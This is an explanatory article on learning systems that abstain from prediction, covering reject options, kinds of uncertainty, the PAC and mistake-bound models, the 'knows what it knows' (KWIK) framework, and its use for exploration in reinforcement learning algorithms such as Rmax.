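# Machine learning systems that recognise their own ignorance and abstain from prediction

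## Why a learner might decline to answer

In machine learning, a system abstains when it outputs "I don't know" instead of a prediction. Papers often write this output as ⊥. Most trained systems have no such output. A classifier that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased will also label a photograph of a bicycle as one or the other, because it has no other labels. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace most of the work on systems that can abstain to C. K. Chow's papers from 1957 and 1970, on when rejecting an input is better than risking an error.

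The benefit of abstaining is easiest to see where errors have serious consequences. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) point out in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* that a doctor with contradictory test results may withhold a diagnosis, which avoids a wrong treatment and prompts another test. They also name credit scoring, predictive policing and the screening of job candidates as areas where giving no output can be better than giving a wrong one.

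Nearly all of this work is in supervised learning, where a program receives inputs paired with their correct labels and has to find a rule that correctly labels new inputs. For example, a program might read a box on a paper form where people write either a 1 or a 7. The inputs are small grey images, and the labels are "1" and "7". The program's designer chooses a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules among which the learner searches for the true one. During training, an algorithm picks a rule from this class that fits the labelled examples. The program then applies that rule to new, unlabelled images.

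*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes an abstaining system as a predictor, which always produces a label, and a rejector, which determines whether the system outputs that label or abstains, written ⊥. The rejector can use the input alone, the predictor's confidence, or both. Some designs merge the two components and treat ⊥ as an additional class. What the rejector should detect depends on why the system might be wrong.

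### Three ways of not knowing

Suppose everyone who supplied training images for the form-reader crossed their sevens. Every 7 in the training set then has a long top stroke and a short bar through the stem, and nearly every 1 is a plain vertical line. Suppose also that the hypothesis class is small and contains the rules "7 if there is a bar" and "7 if there is a long top stroke". The form-reader then receives three new images.

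A learner might decline to answer because the input is ambiguous. Some people who draw a vertical line with a hook at the top mean 1 and others mean 7, and an image of the shape does not contain enough information to tell which. More training images would make the estimated odds of each digit more exact, but they would not remove the uncertainty. Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from noise in the outcome, is called *aleatoric uncertainty*.

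A learner may decline to answer when several rules fit its training data but disagree on a new input. Suppose a program is learning to recognise sevens, and every seven in its training set has both a long top stroke and a bar, while no other digit has either. It is then given a seven with a long top stroke and no bar. A human reader would recognise the digit, but the bar rule and the top-stroke rule give opposite labels, and nothing in the training data favours either rule. One labelled example of an uncrossed seven would rule out the bar rule. Uncertainty of this sort, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and which more data could remove, is called *epistemic*.

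Then the scanner slips and captures the corner of a printed table, with one line along the top and another crossing a vertical line lower down. Both rules return 7, but their agreement is no reason to trust the answer, because the image resembles no training example and neither label is correct. The rejector can't catch this case by comparing the rules with each other, so it has to compare the image with the training images.

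The cases overlap in practice. A large neural network can represent so many rules that, for almost any unfamiliar image, some rules that fit the training data would disagree about the label. Unfamiliarity and disagreement therefore tend to occur together, and a system that abstained at every possible disagreement would hardly answer at all. Distinguishing the cases is still useful because they have different remedies. The scrawl requires a new source of information, such as the other digits in the same person's hand, the uncrossed seven requires one label, and the table corner requires someone to check the scanner.

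### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

The usual division in the literature has two parts where the form-reader has three. Hendrickx and colleagues start from a standard decomposition of the expected squared error of a prediction at an input x:

expected error at x = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the true label, given x. Bias is the gap between the average label and the prediction averaged over all the training sets the learner might have received. Variance is how much the prediction at x changes from one training set to another. *Ambiguity rejection* is abstaining because noise or bias is high. *Novelty rejection* is abstaining because variance is high, which typically happens when x is unlike the training data. The survey presents the two as mutually exclusive, though all three terms in the formula can be large at once.

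The scrawl is a clear case of ambiguity, and the table corner of novelty. The survey includes a real example of novelty, in which the developers of a sleep-stage classifier had recordings only from adults. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time on adults and 66.8% on children. With an outlier detector as the rejector, the system withheld predictions for most of the children.

The uncrossed seven is harder to place. By the definition it belongs under novelty: give the learner a different training set, one that happens to include an uncrossed seven, and it drops the bar rule, so the prediction varies with the data. But the image is not strange in the way a child's sleep recording is strange to a model of adults. It is an ordinary seven minus one stroke, and an outlier detector might well let it through. (And if no training set ever included such a seven, and the algorithm always settled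 on the bar rule, the variance would vanish. The same error would then count as bias, and so as ambiguity.)

The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues is inconsistent here. When they turn from definitions to methods, they classify disagreement among several similar predictors as ambiguity, because they argue that small changes to a model flip its output only near the boundary between classes. Other accounts have the same gap. Ruggieri and Pugnana tie ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty near that boundary, and novelty rejection to poorly estimated parameters for inputs far from the training set, but the uncrossed seven need not be near the boundary or far from the training set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues list four causes of uncertainty, with overlapping classes and wrong training labels under ambiguity, and shifted or rare inputs under novelty. They do not include rival rules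 that fit the same data. It seems better to treat such rules as a separate reason to abstain, especially since the "knows what it knows" model of 2008 is based entirely on them.

Bias is high when the hypothesis class is too limited, for instance when it contains only straight boundaries and the true boundary is curved. Hendrickx and colleagues count this bias as ambiguity, although it is epistemic because a larger class would remove it. "Ambiguity" and "aleatoric" are therefore not quite synonyms, though people often use them that way.

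### Whether the true rule is in the class

A problem is *realisable* when its true rule is in the hypothesis class. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) state this assumption as the existence of a rule in the class with zero error, then question it with an example. A learner predicts whether a papaya will be tasty from its colour and softness, using rules that draw a rectangle in the plane of those two measurements. There is no guarantee that a rectangle separates the tasty papayas from the rest, since two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different.

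In the *agnostic* setting, where realisability is not assumed, no algorithm can guarantee a small error. An algorithm can only guarantee an error close to that of the best rule in the class, and even that rule may have a large error.

A learner that abstains depends more heavily on realisability, the assumption that the true rule is in the class. The rules that agree with everything observed so far make up the *version space*. If the true rule is in the class and the labels are free of noise, it is also in the version space, so when every rule there gives the same label for a new input, that label must be right. Without realisability, the remaining rules can all agree and all be wrong.

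### How the inputs arrive

Any guarantee also needs an assumption about where the inputs come from, and three of them recur.

The strongest assumption is that the inputs are *i.i.d.*, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For a system that reads forms, the training forms and later forms must come from the same population by the same process, and no form can influence the next. The training set is then a fair sample of the forms the system will read later. It may still be unrepresentative by chance, so guarantees based on this assumption carry a small probability of failure.

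A slightly weaker assumption is that the inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally probable. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the converse is false. Forms dealt one at a time from a shuffled stack are exchangeable but not independent, because a form that has already appeared cannot come up again. Some results need only exchangeability. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies streams that mix ordinary inputs with hostile ones. One of its guarantees holds even if an adversary also picks the ordinary inputs, provided the ordinary inputs arrive in random order.

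*Adversarial* inputs are the extreme case, because they can come in any order, including the worst one for the learner. Sometimes there is a real opponent, such as a spammer who adapts to the filter. More often, the assumption covers situations that are too complicated to model statistically. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) adopts it because in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, the program's choices affect which inputs it meets next, so past inputs stop being a fair sample of future ones. A guarantee that holds for adversarial inputs also holds for the other two kinds.

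The adversary must be restricted, because if it could choose the labels freely, it could show the same image forever and declare every prediction wrong. The usual restriction, realisability, lets the adversary choose the inputs and the true rule, but the rule must belong to the class and every label must follow it.

### Two models of learning without abstention

Two older models supply much of the vocabulary for what follows, and neither has a ⊥.

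The *probably approximately correct* (PAC) model goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). The learner receives a batch of labelled i.i.d. examples, outputs a rule, and after that only predicts. A class of rules is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every error level ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, needs only some fixed number of examples to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε. The same number must be enough for every input distribution and every true rule in the class. For a finite class H, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough, and the learner can output any rule in H that fits them all. A rule with error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples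 is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound. With 1,000 rules, a 5% error level and a 1% chance of failure, 231 examples are enough.

The *mistake-bound* model, which Littlestone (1988) introduced in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, has no separate training phase. In each round the learner sees an input, must predict its label, and then finds out the true one. The inputs are adversarial and the problem is realisable. A *mistake bound* is the most errors the learner can make over a run of any length. It depends on how the learner uses the version space, the set of rules that fit the labels seen so far. If the learner follows an arbitrary rule from the version space, each error may eliminate only that rule, and the bound is |H| − 1. If it takes a majority vote of the version space, each error eliminates at least half of the rules, and the bound falls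 to log₂|H|. For 1,000 rules, the learner can make at most 999 errors with the first method and 9 with the second. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the voting method by its usual name, Halving.

Li and colleagues note that any mistake-bound algorithm can serve as the basis for a PAC algorithm for the same class, but the converse does not always hold. It fails for threshold rules, which label a number between 0 and 1 "low" if it falls below some cut-off and "high" otherwise. These rules are easy to learn from i.i.d. examples, because only inputs between the largest "low" example and the smallest "high" one remain in doubt, and the chance of a new input landing there shrinks as examples accumulate. But an adversary can ask about 1/2, declare the prediction wrong, move to 1/4 or 3/4 as the label requires, and keep halving the interval. Some cut-off always fits the labels given so far, so the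 adversary can force errors indefinitely.

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Its Littlestone dimension is the smallest mistake bound that any algorithm can achieve. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning from i.i.d. inputs, but learning from adversarial inputs requires a finite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 and an infinite Littlestone dimension.

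A PAC learner with 5% error is wrong on about one input in twenty and gives no sign of which one. A mistake-bound learner may err only nine times, but nobody can say when the ninth mistake will come. Either learner could mark doubtful inputs by outputting ⊥. But a system that always abstains never errs, and the adversary who halves the interval can push a cautious learner towards always abstaining, since it will output ⊥ at each new midpoint. A guarantee about errors therefore means little without one about how often the system abstains.

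## The "knows what it knows" model of 2008

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) is a model of learning in which every answer must be right and the learner may abstain only a limited number of times. Li and colleagues published it in 2008, and a longer journal version followed in 2011. The requirement that answers never be wrong goes back to *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988).

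Rivest and Sloan's learner takes a batch of labelled i.i.d. examples and outputs a program that can return "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner *reliable* if the program returns "Yes" only for positive cases and "No" only for negative ones. A program that always abstains would meet this definition, so they also require the program to be useful, meaning that for any ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it abstains on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

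Rivest and Sloan's running example is the American tax rule on who counts as a dependant. A few thousand example families may not include a taxpayer who supports a great-great-great-granddaughter because everyone in between has died. A PAC learner may get such a rare case wrong, while a reliable learner has to abstain. In their method, a teacher splits the rule into small parts, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one part at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples, whereas a PAC learner would pick one. If all the formulas for a part agree on a new case, their answer is correct, because the true formula is among them. If they disagree, the program may abstain, and it can also report which part caused the disagreement.

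*Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning" as later names for this idea. In all these versions, the fraction ε makes sense only if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Li and colleagues wanted a guarantee for adversarial inputs, so they replaced the fraction with a count.

### The protocol

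The name KWIK comes from Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who needed a learner that could report whether its own estimates were accurate enough to act on. Li and colleagues turned the requirement into a general model. Before a run starts, the learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks a true rule h* from H and keeps it hidden. Each round then goes as follows:

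1. The environment picks any input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or ⊥.
3. If the learner outputs a prediction, it must be within ε of the true value y = h*(x). One prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure. The learner receives no label in this round.
4. If the learner outputs ⊥, it observes the label, which may be y itself or a noisy reading of y.

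The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The total number of abstentions in a run must be at most B(ε, δ), the *KWIK bound*, which should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The parameters ε and δ have different meanings in KWIK and in the PAC model. A PAC learner may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of inputs. In KWIK, ε is the largest permitted gap between a numerical prediction and the true value, and this limit applies to every prediction. With noiseless yes/no labels, a prediction is either right or wrong, so ε has no effect.

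The other number, δ, limits the chance of even one bad answer in the entire run. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must contain no bad answer, however long they last. This is much stricter than a low error rate. A learner with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error on each answer has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 answers without an error. The learners described below can meet the stricter standard because they can fail only through noise in the labels, and they observe at most B labels.

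When observations are noisy, the learner has to predict the average label or the probability of a label, not the next observation. A learner that has established that a coin is fair should answer 0.5, not abstain merely because the next toss is unpredictable. In this model, ⊥ therefore stands only for epistemic uncertainty. For the ambiguous scrawl, the form-reader would eventually give an answer such as "a 7 in half of all cases".

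### A navigation problem

Li and colleagues motivate the model with the example of a program that must travel from a start to a goal along one of three paths. Every edge on the map has a vector of three numbers, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0]. The program is given the map and the edge vectors but not w. In each episode it travels one path and observes the cost of every edge it crosses. It should minimise the number of episodes in which it doesn't take the lowest-cost path.

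Each path includes four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The paths differ in their other edges:

| Path | Other edges | True cost | Least-squares estimate after one trip on the middle path | What the observed costs imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | 12 + 2w₃, with w₃ unknown |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

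(Li and colleagues first list the bottom path at 15, but its edges add up to 14, the figure they use later.)

Suppose the program starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It observes that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule, finds weights that minimise the squared error on the data. Infinitely many weight vectors satisfy these two equations and so have zero error. A natural choice is [1, 1, 1], the shortest of them. With those weights, the middle path appears to have the lowest cost, so the program keeps taking it, observing the same costs and arriving at the same weights. More trips on the middle path will not show that the weights are wrong, because they fit every observation perfectly.

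A KWIK learner checks whether the observed costs determine the cost of a new edge. The vector [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is. The bottom path therefore costs 14, and the program can ignore it without trying it. But no combination of [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for that edge.

The program assumes for now that the unknown cost is zero, which is safe if costs can't be negative. Under that assumption, the top path has the lowest total cost, 12. In the second episode, the program takes the top path and finds that the edge does cost zero. It has now observed three linearly independent vectors, which is enough to solve for w and predict every cost on the map.

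In d dimensions, each episode either follows a cheapest path or reveals the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. There can be at most d such vectors, so the program takes at most d suboptimal trips. Without noise, the learner has a KWIK bound of d for the same reason.

### Enumeration

Li and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any finite hypothesis class H when the labels are noise-free. It keeps the version space V, which starts as the whole of H. If all the hypotheses in V assign the same label to an input, the algorithm outputs that label. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥, observes the true label, and deletes every hypothesis that assigned a different one.

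The algorithm never gives a wrong answer, because the true rule always stays in V and a unanimous V must agree with it.

The algorithm also abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Whenever it abstains, at least two rules in V disagree about the input, so at least one of them is wrong and the algorithm deletes it. V starts with |H| rules and never loses the true one, so at most |H| − 1 rules can be deleted.

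Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One of its n patrons, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows that both exist but not who they are, and wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight.

With three patrons, A, B and C, there are six possible rules, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker. If all three patrons come, every rule predicts peace, so the owner can answer on the first night. If only A and B come, the rules give different predictions, so the owner abstains, and then sees a fight. The absent patron, C, must therefore be the peacemaker, and the instigator is A or B. If A and C come the next night, the owner can predict peace because C is there, without knowing whether A or B is the instigator. If A later comes alone, the owner must abstain once more, and the outcome will show which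 of the two it is.

A learner could also memorise the outcome for each group and abstain whenever a group is new. This works for any finite set of inputs, and the learner abstains at most once per input. With 20 patrons, that means up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, abstentions, while enumeration considers 20 × 19 = 380 rules and abstains at most 379 times.

Still, requiring unanimity can cause many more abstentions than a majority vote causes mistakes. With 1,000 rules, Halving makes at most 9 mistakes, while enumeration may abstain 999 times because each abstention may eliminate only one rule. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that no algorithm can do better for some classes. Enumeration also has to check every remaining rule in every round, which is impractical when the class is exponentially large.

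### An infinite class with a bound of three

The bound |H| − 1 is useless for an infinite class, but some infinite classes have enough structure for a KWIK learner to succeed with few abstentions. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, each input is a point in a plane, and the correct output is its distance from a hidden point c. Although c could be in infinitely many positions, the learner needs only three abstentions.

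Suppose c is (3, 4) and the first input is (0, 0). The learner abstains and observes the distance 5, so c must lie on a circle of radius 5 around the origin. The next input is (6, 0). The learner abstains again and observes 5 again, which gives a second circle that crosses the first at (3, 4) and (3, −4). If the next input is (10, 0), both candidates are √65 ≈ 8.06 away, so the learner can give the right distance although it still doesn't know where c is. It can do the same for every point on the line through the first two inputs. If the input is (0, 4), the candidates are 3 and about 8.54 away, so the learner abstains for the third time. It observes 3, which rules out (3, −4), and from then on it can answer everything.

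An adversary might choose every later input from the line through the first two. The learner would never find c, but it would answer all those inputs correctly, which is all the model requires. In d dimensions the bound becomes d + 1.

### Learning the bias of a coin

With noisy labels, one observation is no longer enough to determine the answer. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability p of heads. The only input is the question "what is p?", and the learner sees one toss each time it abstains. It should abstain until it has seen T tosses, then always answer with p̂, the proportion of heads in those tosses.

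Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives the size of T. The probability that p̂ differs from p by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

B(ε, δ) = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 184.4, so the learner needs 185 tosses. Reducing the failure probability δ to 0.001 raises the number to 381. Reducing ε to 0.01 while keeping δ at 0.05 raises it to 18,445. Extra confidence adds relatively few abstentions because δ appears inside a logarithm, while halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of abstentions.

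The learner computes p̂ once and repeats it in every later round, so either all its answers are within ε of p or none are. A 5% failure probability can therefore apply to the whole run, however long it is.

### Linear rules with noise

In the navigation problem, the learner could work out an edge's cost exactly if the edge's vector was a linear combination of vectors the learner had seen. That test is not enough when the observed costs are noisy. After one trip over the edge [1, 0, 0], the learner has seen the vector but has only one noisy reading of w₁, which may be far off.

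Strehl and Littman solved this version of the problem. Their inputs are vectors x with n components and length at most 1, and the average label for x is θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector. The learner must predict θ·x to within ε. It stores every input on which it abstained, with the observed label, and computes the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the stored inputs. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how much of the stored data lies along it. A direction with an eigenvalue of at least 1 counts as explored. The learner splits each new input into a part along explored directions and a remainder, and tests each part.

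For the explored part, the learner tests whether it has enough data to average out the noise. It writes this part of x as a weighted sum of stored inputs, choosing the shortest weight vector q̄ that works. If the same input of length 1 has come up m times before, each copy gets a weight of 1/m, and the length of q̄ is 1/√m, which shrinks at the same rate as the standard error of an average. The input passes the test if the length of q̄ is at most a threshold α₁.

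The learner also tests whether x points too far in directions where it has little data, by checking that the length of the remainder, v̄, is at most another threshold, α₂. The averaging test can't replace this one, because it would pass an input that lies wholly in unexplored directions, about which the learner has almost no information. Such an input has no explored part, so its q̄ is zero.

If the input passes both tests, the learner predicts with the least-squares estimate θ̂, chosen from vectors of length at most 1. Otherwise it abstains and stores the new observation.

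The proof that its predictions are accurate depends on an inequality:

error at x ≤ ‖q̄‖ · Δ + 2‖v̄‖

Here Δ measures how much the predictions of θ̂ and θ differ across all the stored inputs. Strehl and Littman set α₂ = ε/4, so the term with v̄ contributes at most ε/2. Since ‖q̄‖ is also small, an error above ε would require a very large Δ. But an estimate that differs so much from θ on the stored inputs would, with high probability, fit their labels worse than θ does, so it would not be the least-squares solution.

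The resulting KWIK bound is of order n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten-dimensional inputs and ε = 0.1, n³/ε⁴ is ten million, whereas the noise-free learner abstains at most ten times. The noise-free result therefore depended heavily on exact labels, although ten million is a worst-case guarantee and actual runs may need far fewer abstentions. Strehl and Littman took q̄ and v̄ from earlier work by Auer, who assumed inputs fixed in advance, but their own analysis also covers inputs that depend on earlier inputs and labels, as happens when the learner's predictions guide a program's actions.

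### Combining learners

Each of the learners described so far handles a simple class, but Li and colleagues also show how to combine them into learners for more complicated classes.

In the *input-partition* construction, the inputs fall into separate groups and each group has its own learner. Suppose each input names one of ten coins, and each coin has its own learner. If each learner may fail with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one fails could be close to 0.5. To keep that chance to at most 0.05, each learner must use δ/10 = 0.005, which raises its bound from 185 to 300 tosses, so the combined learner may abstain up to 3,000 times. Rmax and similar reinforcement learning algorithms estimate transition probabilities in this way, with one coin for each combination of state, action and next state.

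The *cross-product* construction handles inputs and outputs with several components, such as the position, speed and fuel level of a vehicle. Each component has its own learner, and the combined learner abstains if any of them does. The combined learner's bound is again the sum of the individual learners' bounds, with δ divided among them. In general, the bound cannot be smaller than this sum, because an adversary may be able to choose inputs that make the components abstain in different rounds.

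The *union* construction applies when the true rule belongs to one of k classes but the learner doesn't know which. It runs a learner for each class and answers only if all of them answer and agree. Otherwise it abstains, observes the label, passes it to the learners that abstained, and discards any that predicted wrongly. If the learner for class i has a KWIK bound of Bᵢ, the combined learner abstains at most B₁ + … + B_k + (k − 1) times. At most B₁ + … + B_k of the abstentions come from a learner that itself abstained, and each of the others eliminates at least one learner. (Li and colleagues print 1 − k in place of k − 1, but their proof gives k − 1.)

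One example of a union learner combines two classes of rules: those of the form |x − c|, the distance between x and an unknown number c, and all straight lines. The union learner abstains on the inputs 2 and 8, and observes the labels 2 and 4. The only rules that fit both observations are |x − 4| in the distance class and x/3 + 4/3 in the line class. For the input 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the line learner predicts 5/3. Each learner assumes that its own class contains the true rule, but their predictions differ, so at least one assumption is false. The union learner therefore abstains again, observes the label 3, and discards the line learner.

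Without noise, one disagreement is enough to choose between two learners, but a single noisy label can't show which one is wrong. For yes/no observations, the noisy version runs both learners at a stricter accuracy of ε/4. If their predicted probabilities differ by at most ε, the combined learner outputs the midpoint. Otherwise, it abstains and adds each learner's squared error to that learner's running total. After enough disagreements, the learner with the smaller total is very probably the right one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 3,276 disagreements to choose between the two, on top of the learners' own abstentions.

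### How KWIK compares with the older models

| Model | Inputs | When the learner sees labels | Errors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | i.i.d. | During training | On at most a share ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ | None |
| Mistake-bound | Adversarial | After every prediction | At most a fixed number over the run | None |
| Reliable learning | i.i.d. | During training | None | On at most a share ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ |
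| KWIK | Adversarial | After each abstention | None, with probability at least 1 − δ | At most B over the run |

Without noise, a KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) includes a short proof. The learner can be wrong only on these guesses, and it would have abstained at most B times, so it makes at most B mistakes. The mistake-bound model reveals the label after every prediction, so the learner still gets the labels it would have received by abstaining.

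The reverse conversion fails because a mistake-bound learner doesn't indicate which of its predictions are guesses. Suppose exactly one of the 2ⁿ codes of n bits opens a lock. A mistake-bound learner can predict "no" for every code until that turns out to be wrong, so it makes only one mistake. A KWIK learner can't risk predicting "no" for an untried code, so it may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as a special case of online learning with abstention in which each abstention has a finite loss, each mistake has an infinite loss, and the learner sees the label in every round.

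KWIK is also more demanding than Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning. Suppose a noise-free KWIK learner with bound B runs on m i.i.d. inputs. It abstains at most B times, so its chance of abstaining on the next input, averaged over the rounds, is at most B/m. Freezing the learner at a randomly chosen round therefore gives a program that never errs and, if m is large enough, seldom abstains. But some reliably learnable classes, such as threshold rules, have no finite KWIK bound. A reliable learner seldom abstains on threshold rules after enough i.i.d. examples, while the adversary who keeps halving the interval would make a KWIK learner abstain every time.

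According to *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021), a learner that sees only labels often needs an infeasible or even infinite number of examples to learn reliably. One way round this is to let the learner ask more informative questions than "what is the label of this input?"

### Open problems

Li and colleagues posed four open questions, including whether *selective sampling* algorithms could satisfy the KWIK conditions. These algorithms also request only some of the labels, but they request them at random and limit the expected number of mistakes, whereas a KWIK learner must, with high probability, make none.

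They also asked for a measure of a hypothesis class that would give its KWIK bound, as the VC and Littlestone dimensions do for the older models. Without one, they could only list particular classes that were learnable. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives a partial answer for learners that may make a limited number of mistakes. It reports that the extended Littlestone dimension determines how many abstentions to expect in that setting.

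Another open question was whether a general method could make a noise-free KWIK learner handle noise. Strehl and Littman had handled noise for linear rules, but their analysis was specific to that class. In 2008 no bound was known for the hidden point in the plane when the distances are noisy.

Every accuracy guarantee in the model assumes realisability, meaning that the true rule is in H. If it isn't, the limit on abstentions must still hold, but the answers may be wrong. Suppose the bar has no peacemaker and A always starts a fight. When all three patrons come on the first night, every rule in the class predicts peace, so the owner predicts peace and is wrong. Under the protocol the learner sees a label only after abstaining, so the owner would repeat this error whenever all three came.

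In enumeration, an empty version space proves that the true rule is outside the class. With yes/no labels, however, the version space never becomes empty. The algorithm abstains only when some of the remaining rules predict "yes" and others "no", so at least one rule survives whichever label it then observes. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt the model to true rules outside the class.

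## Using "I don't know" to decide what to explore

In the navigation problem, the program provisionally treated an unknown edge cost as zero, so it took the top path, which turned out to be the best. Li and colleagues designed the KWIK model for this kind of exploration in reinforcement learning, where the learning program is called the *agent* and its actions earn rewards.

The standard description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted sum of future rewards. If no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ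 = 0.9.

An agent that knew all the probabilities and rewards could compute the best action in every state. A learning agent has to estimate them, and it gets data only about the actions it takes.

### Rmax

Rmax, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A state–action pair is *unknown* until its count reaches a threshold m, and *known* afterwards. The agent plans with its estimated probabilities for known pairs and assumes the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), for unknown ones.

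Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is in a corridor where it can collect 0.5 at every step, which is worth 5 in total. It has never opened a door elsewhere, so Rmax assigns opening it the maximum value of 10. If the door is three steps away and the agent collects no reward on the way, the plan to open it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the agent goes. If the door is seven steps away, the plan is worth only 4.78, and the agent stays in the corridor. Staying is then the right choice whatever is behind the door, because even the best possible outcome is worth less after the walk than staying. So the agent either acts well or goes to collect data it lacks, and it can collect such data only a limited number of times because every state-action pair becomes known after m trials.

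### Replacing the count with a KWIK learner

An algorithm that only counts visits has to learn about each state-action pair separately. A robot that has crossed a carpet a hundred times would still have to try each action m times on every new square of that carpet.

KWIK-Rmax replaces the count with a KWIK learner. A pair is known if the learner predicts its outcome and unknown if the learner outputs ⊥. When the agent acts on an unknown pair, it gives the learner the observed outcome as the label. The agent may query thousands of other pairs while planning, but only the pair on which it acts counts as a round of the KWIK protocol. Rmax is the special case in which the learner keeps a separate set of coins for each pair. A learner with more structure can predict the outcomes of pairs that the agent has never tried, as the navigation program could predict the cost of the edge [0, 1, 1].

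KWIK allows adversarial inputs because an agent influences its own inputs, and this influence matters most when the agent plans. Suppose a model is wrong about 1% of the situations the agent has met so far, and all these errors are in one side passage where the model predicts too much reward. A planner selects for high predicted reward, so the next plan may send the agent through that passage every day. A PAC guarantee no longer applies once the new plan changes the inputs, but the KWIK guarantee still does.

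### What the agent is guaranteed

The usual measure of success is the *sample complexity of exploration*, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is not ε-optimal, meaning that its expected future reward from the current state is more than ε below the best achievable. Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009), in *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, set out the three conditions that the standard proof needs. First, the agent's model must not underestimate the best achievable value by more than ε, which optimism ensures. Second, for the known pairs, the value of the agent's plan in the model must be within ε of its value under the true probabilities, which the accuracy of the KWIK learner ensures. Third, the agent must meet unknown pairs only a bounded number of times, which the KWIK bound B ensures.

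Consider the next H steps, where H is large enough that rewards beyond it hardly matter. If the agent is unlikely to meet an unknown pair in that time, its model is accurate for nearly everything it will do, and its policy is close to optimal. Otherwise it has a chance of at least roughly ε(1 − γ) of meeting one and learning something. That can happen at most B times, so the agent spends about HB/(ε(1 − γ)) steps in this second situation. With H of order ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), the number of steps that are not ε-optimal is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

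(B + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − γ)²) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

In words, if the KWIK bound is polynomial, so is the number of poor steps.

The bound B in this formula is for an accuracy much finer than ε, because small errors in the transition probabilities accumulate over a long plan. Brunskill and colleagues require the predicted and true distributions of the next state to be within ε(1 − γ)²/(2γ) of each other, which is 0.00056 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The coin learner would need about six million tosses to estimate one coin's probability of heads that closely with δ = 0.05. The guarantee means that the number of poor steps doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but it's of little use for predicting how long a real robot will take.

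### A four-level learner

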